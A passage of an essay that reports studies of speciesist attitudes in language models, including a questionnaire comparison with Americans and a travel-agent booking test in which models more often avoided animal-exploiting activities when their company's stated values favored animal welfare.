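Tests suggest that language models have absorbed roughly the attitudes of the societies whose text they learned from. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements, such as one praising a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They classified 49% of the statements about fur as morally wrong, and 28% of those about meat. These results are a failure if all the statements are wrong, which is the test's premise, but they are close to what one would expect if the standard is what people endorse now.

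The models also treated some species differently from others, as their users do. Asked to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating pigs, cows and chickens, four models complied with 59% of the prompts. When the animals were cats, dogs or dolphins, their responses objected to 95%. But on a questionnaire that measures speciesism from 1 to 7, seven models scored lower than Americans, between 1.8 and 3.3 compared with an average of about 3.6. Yet when choosing which of two sinking boats to rescue, the models nearly always saved one person over a hundred dogs or pigs, and did so more consistently than American adults.

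These are answers to questions, and an AI system's answers may differ from its actions, just as a shopper's do. Brazilek and colleagues therefore had ten models act as travel agents that could buy tickets. In each of 13 scenarios, a customer asked enthusiastically for an experience without mentioning animals. One customer, in Seville, wanted an authentic local spectacle, and the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. An agent choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. Nine of the ten models did significantly worse, and GPT-5.5 avoided it only 19% of the time.

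The test can't show that the models are as callous as the 65% figure makes them look. The researchers deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to the request, so an agent that simply did as the customer asked would usually choose it. They don't yet have figures on what human travel agents would book.

The second half of the experiment is more informative. The researchers changed the instructions so that the agent worked for a travel company that favors trips that are good for people, animals and places. The instructions didn't mention any particular activity.

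| Model | Avoided animal exploitation, neutral company | Avoided animal exploitation, ethical company |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 21% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 54% |

All ten models improved, by an average of 48 percentage points. So most of them could recognize the harmful options when their role gave them a reason to, though part of the gain may only reflect their skill at following instructions. The company's values changed the booking even though the customer's request stayed the same. Standards for a role would work this way if businesses alone wrote them.

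Public debate also seems to matter. With the neutral company, the models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1%. Across the 13 scenarios, they were more likely to avoid an activity if a larger share of the writing and searches about it concerned animal welfare (a rank correlation of 0.58). This is tentative with so few scenarios, but it fits the idea that the models pick up the objections people voice most often.

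Brazilek and colleagues suggest that future tests use meal planning. Such a test would be closer to Helen's weekly shop, especially if the customer had once told the assistant that she hates what happens to chickens.
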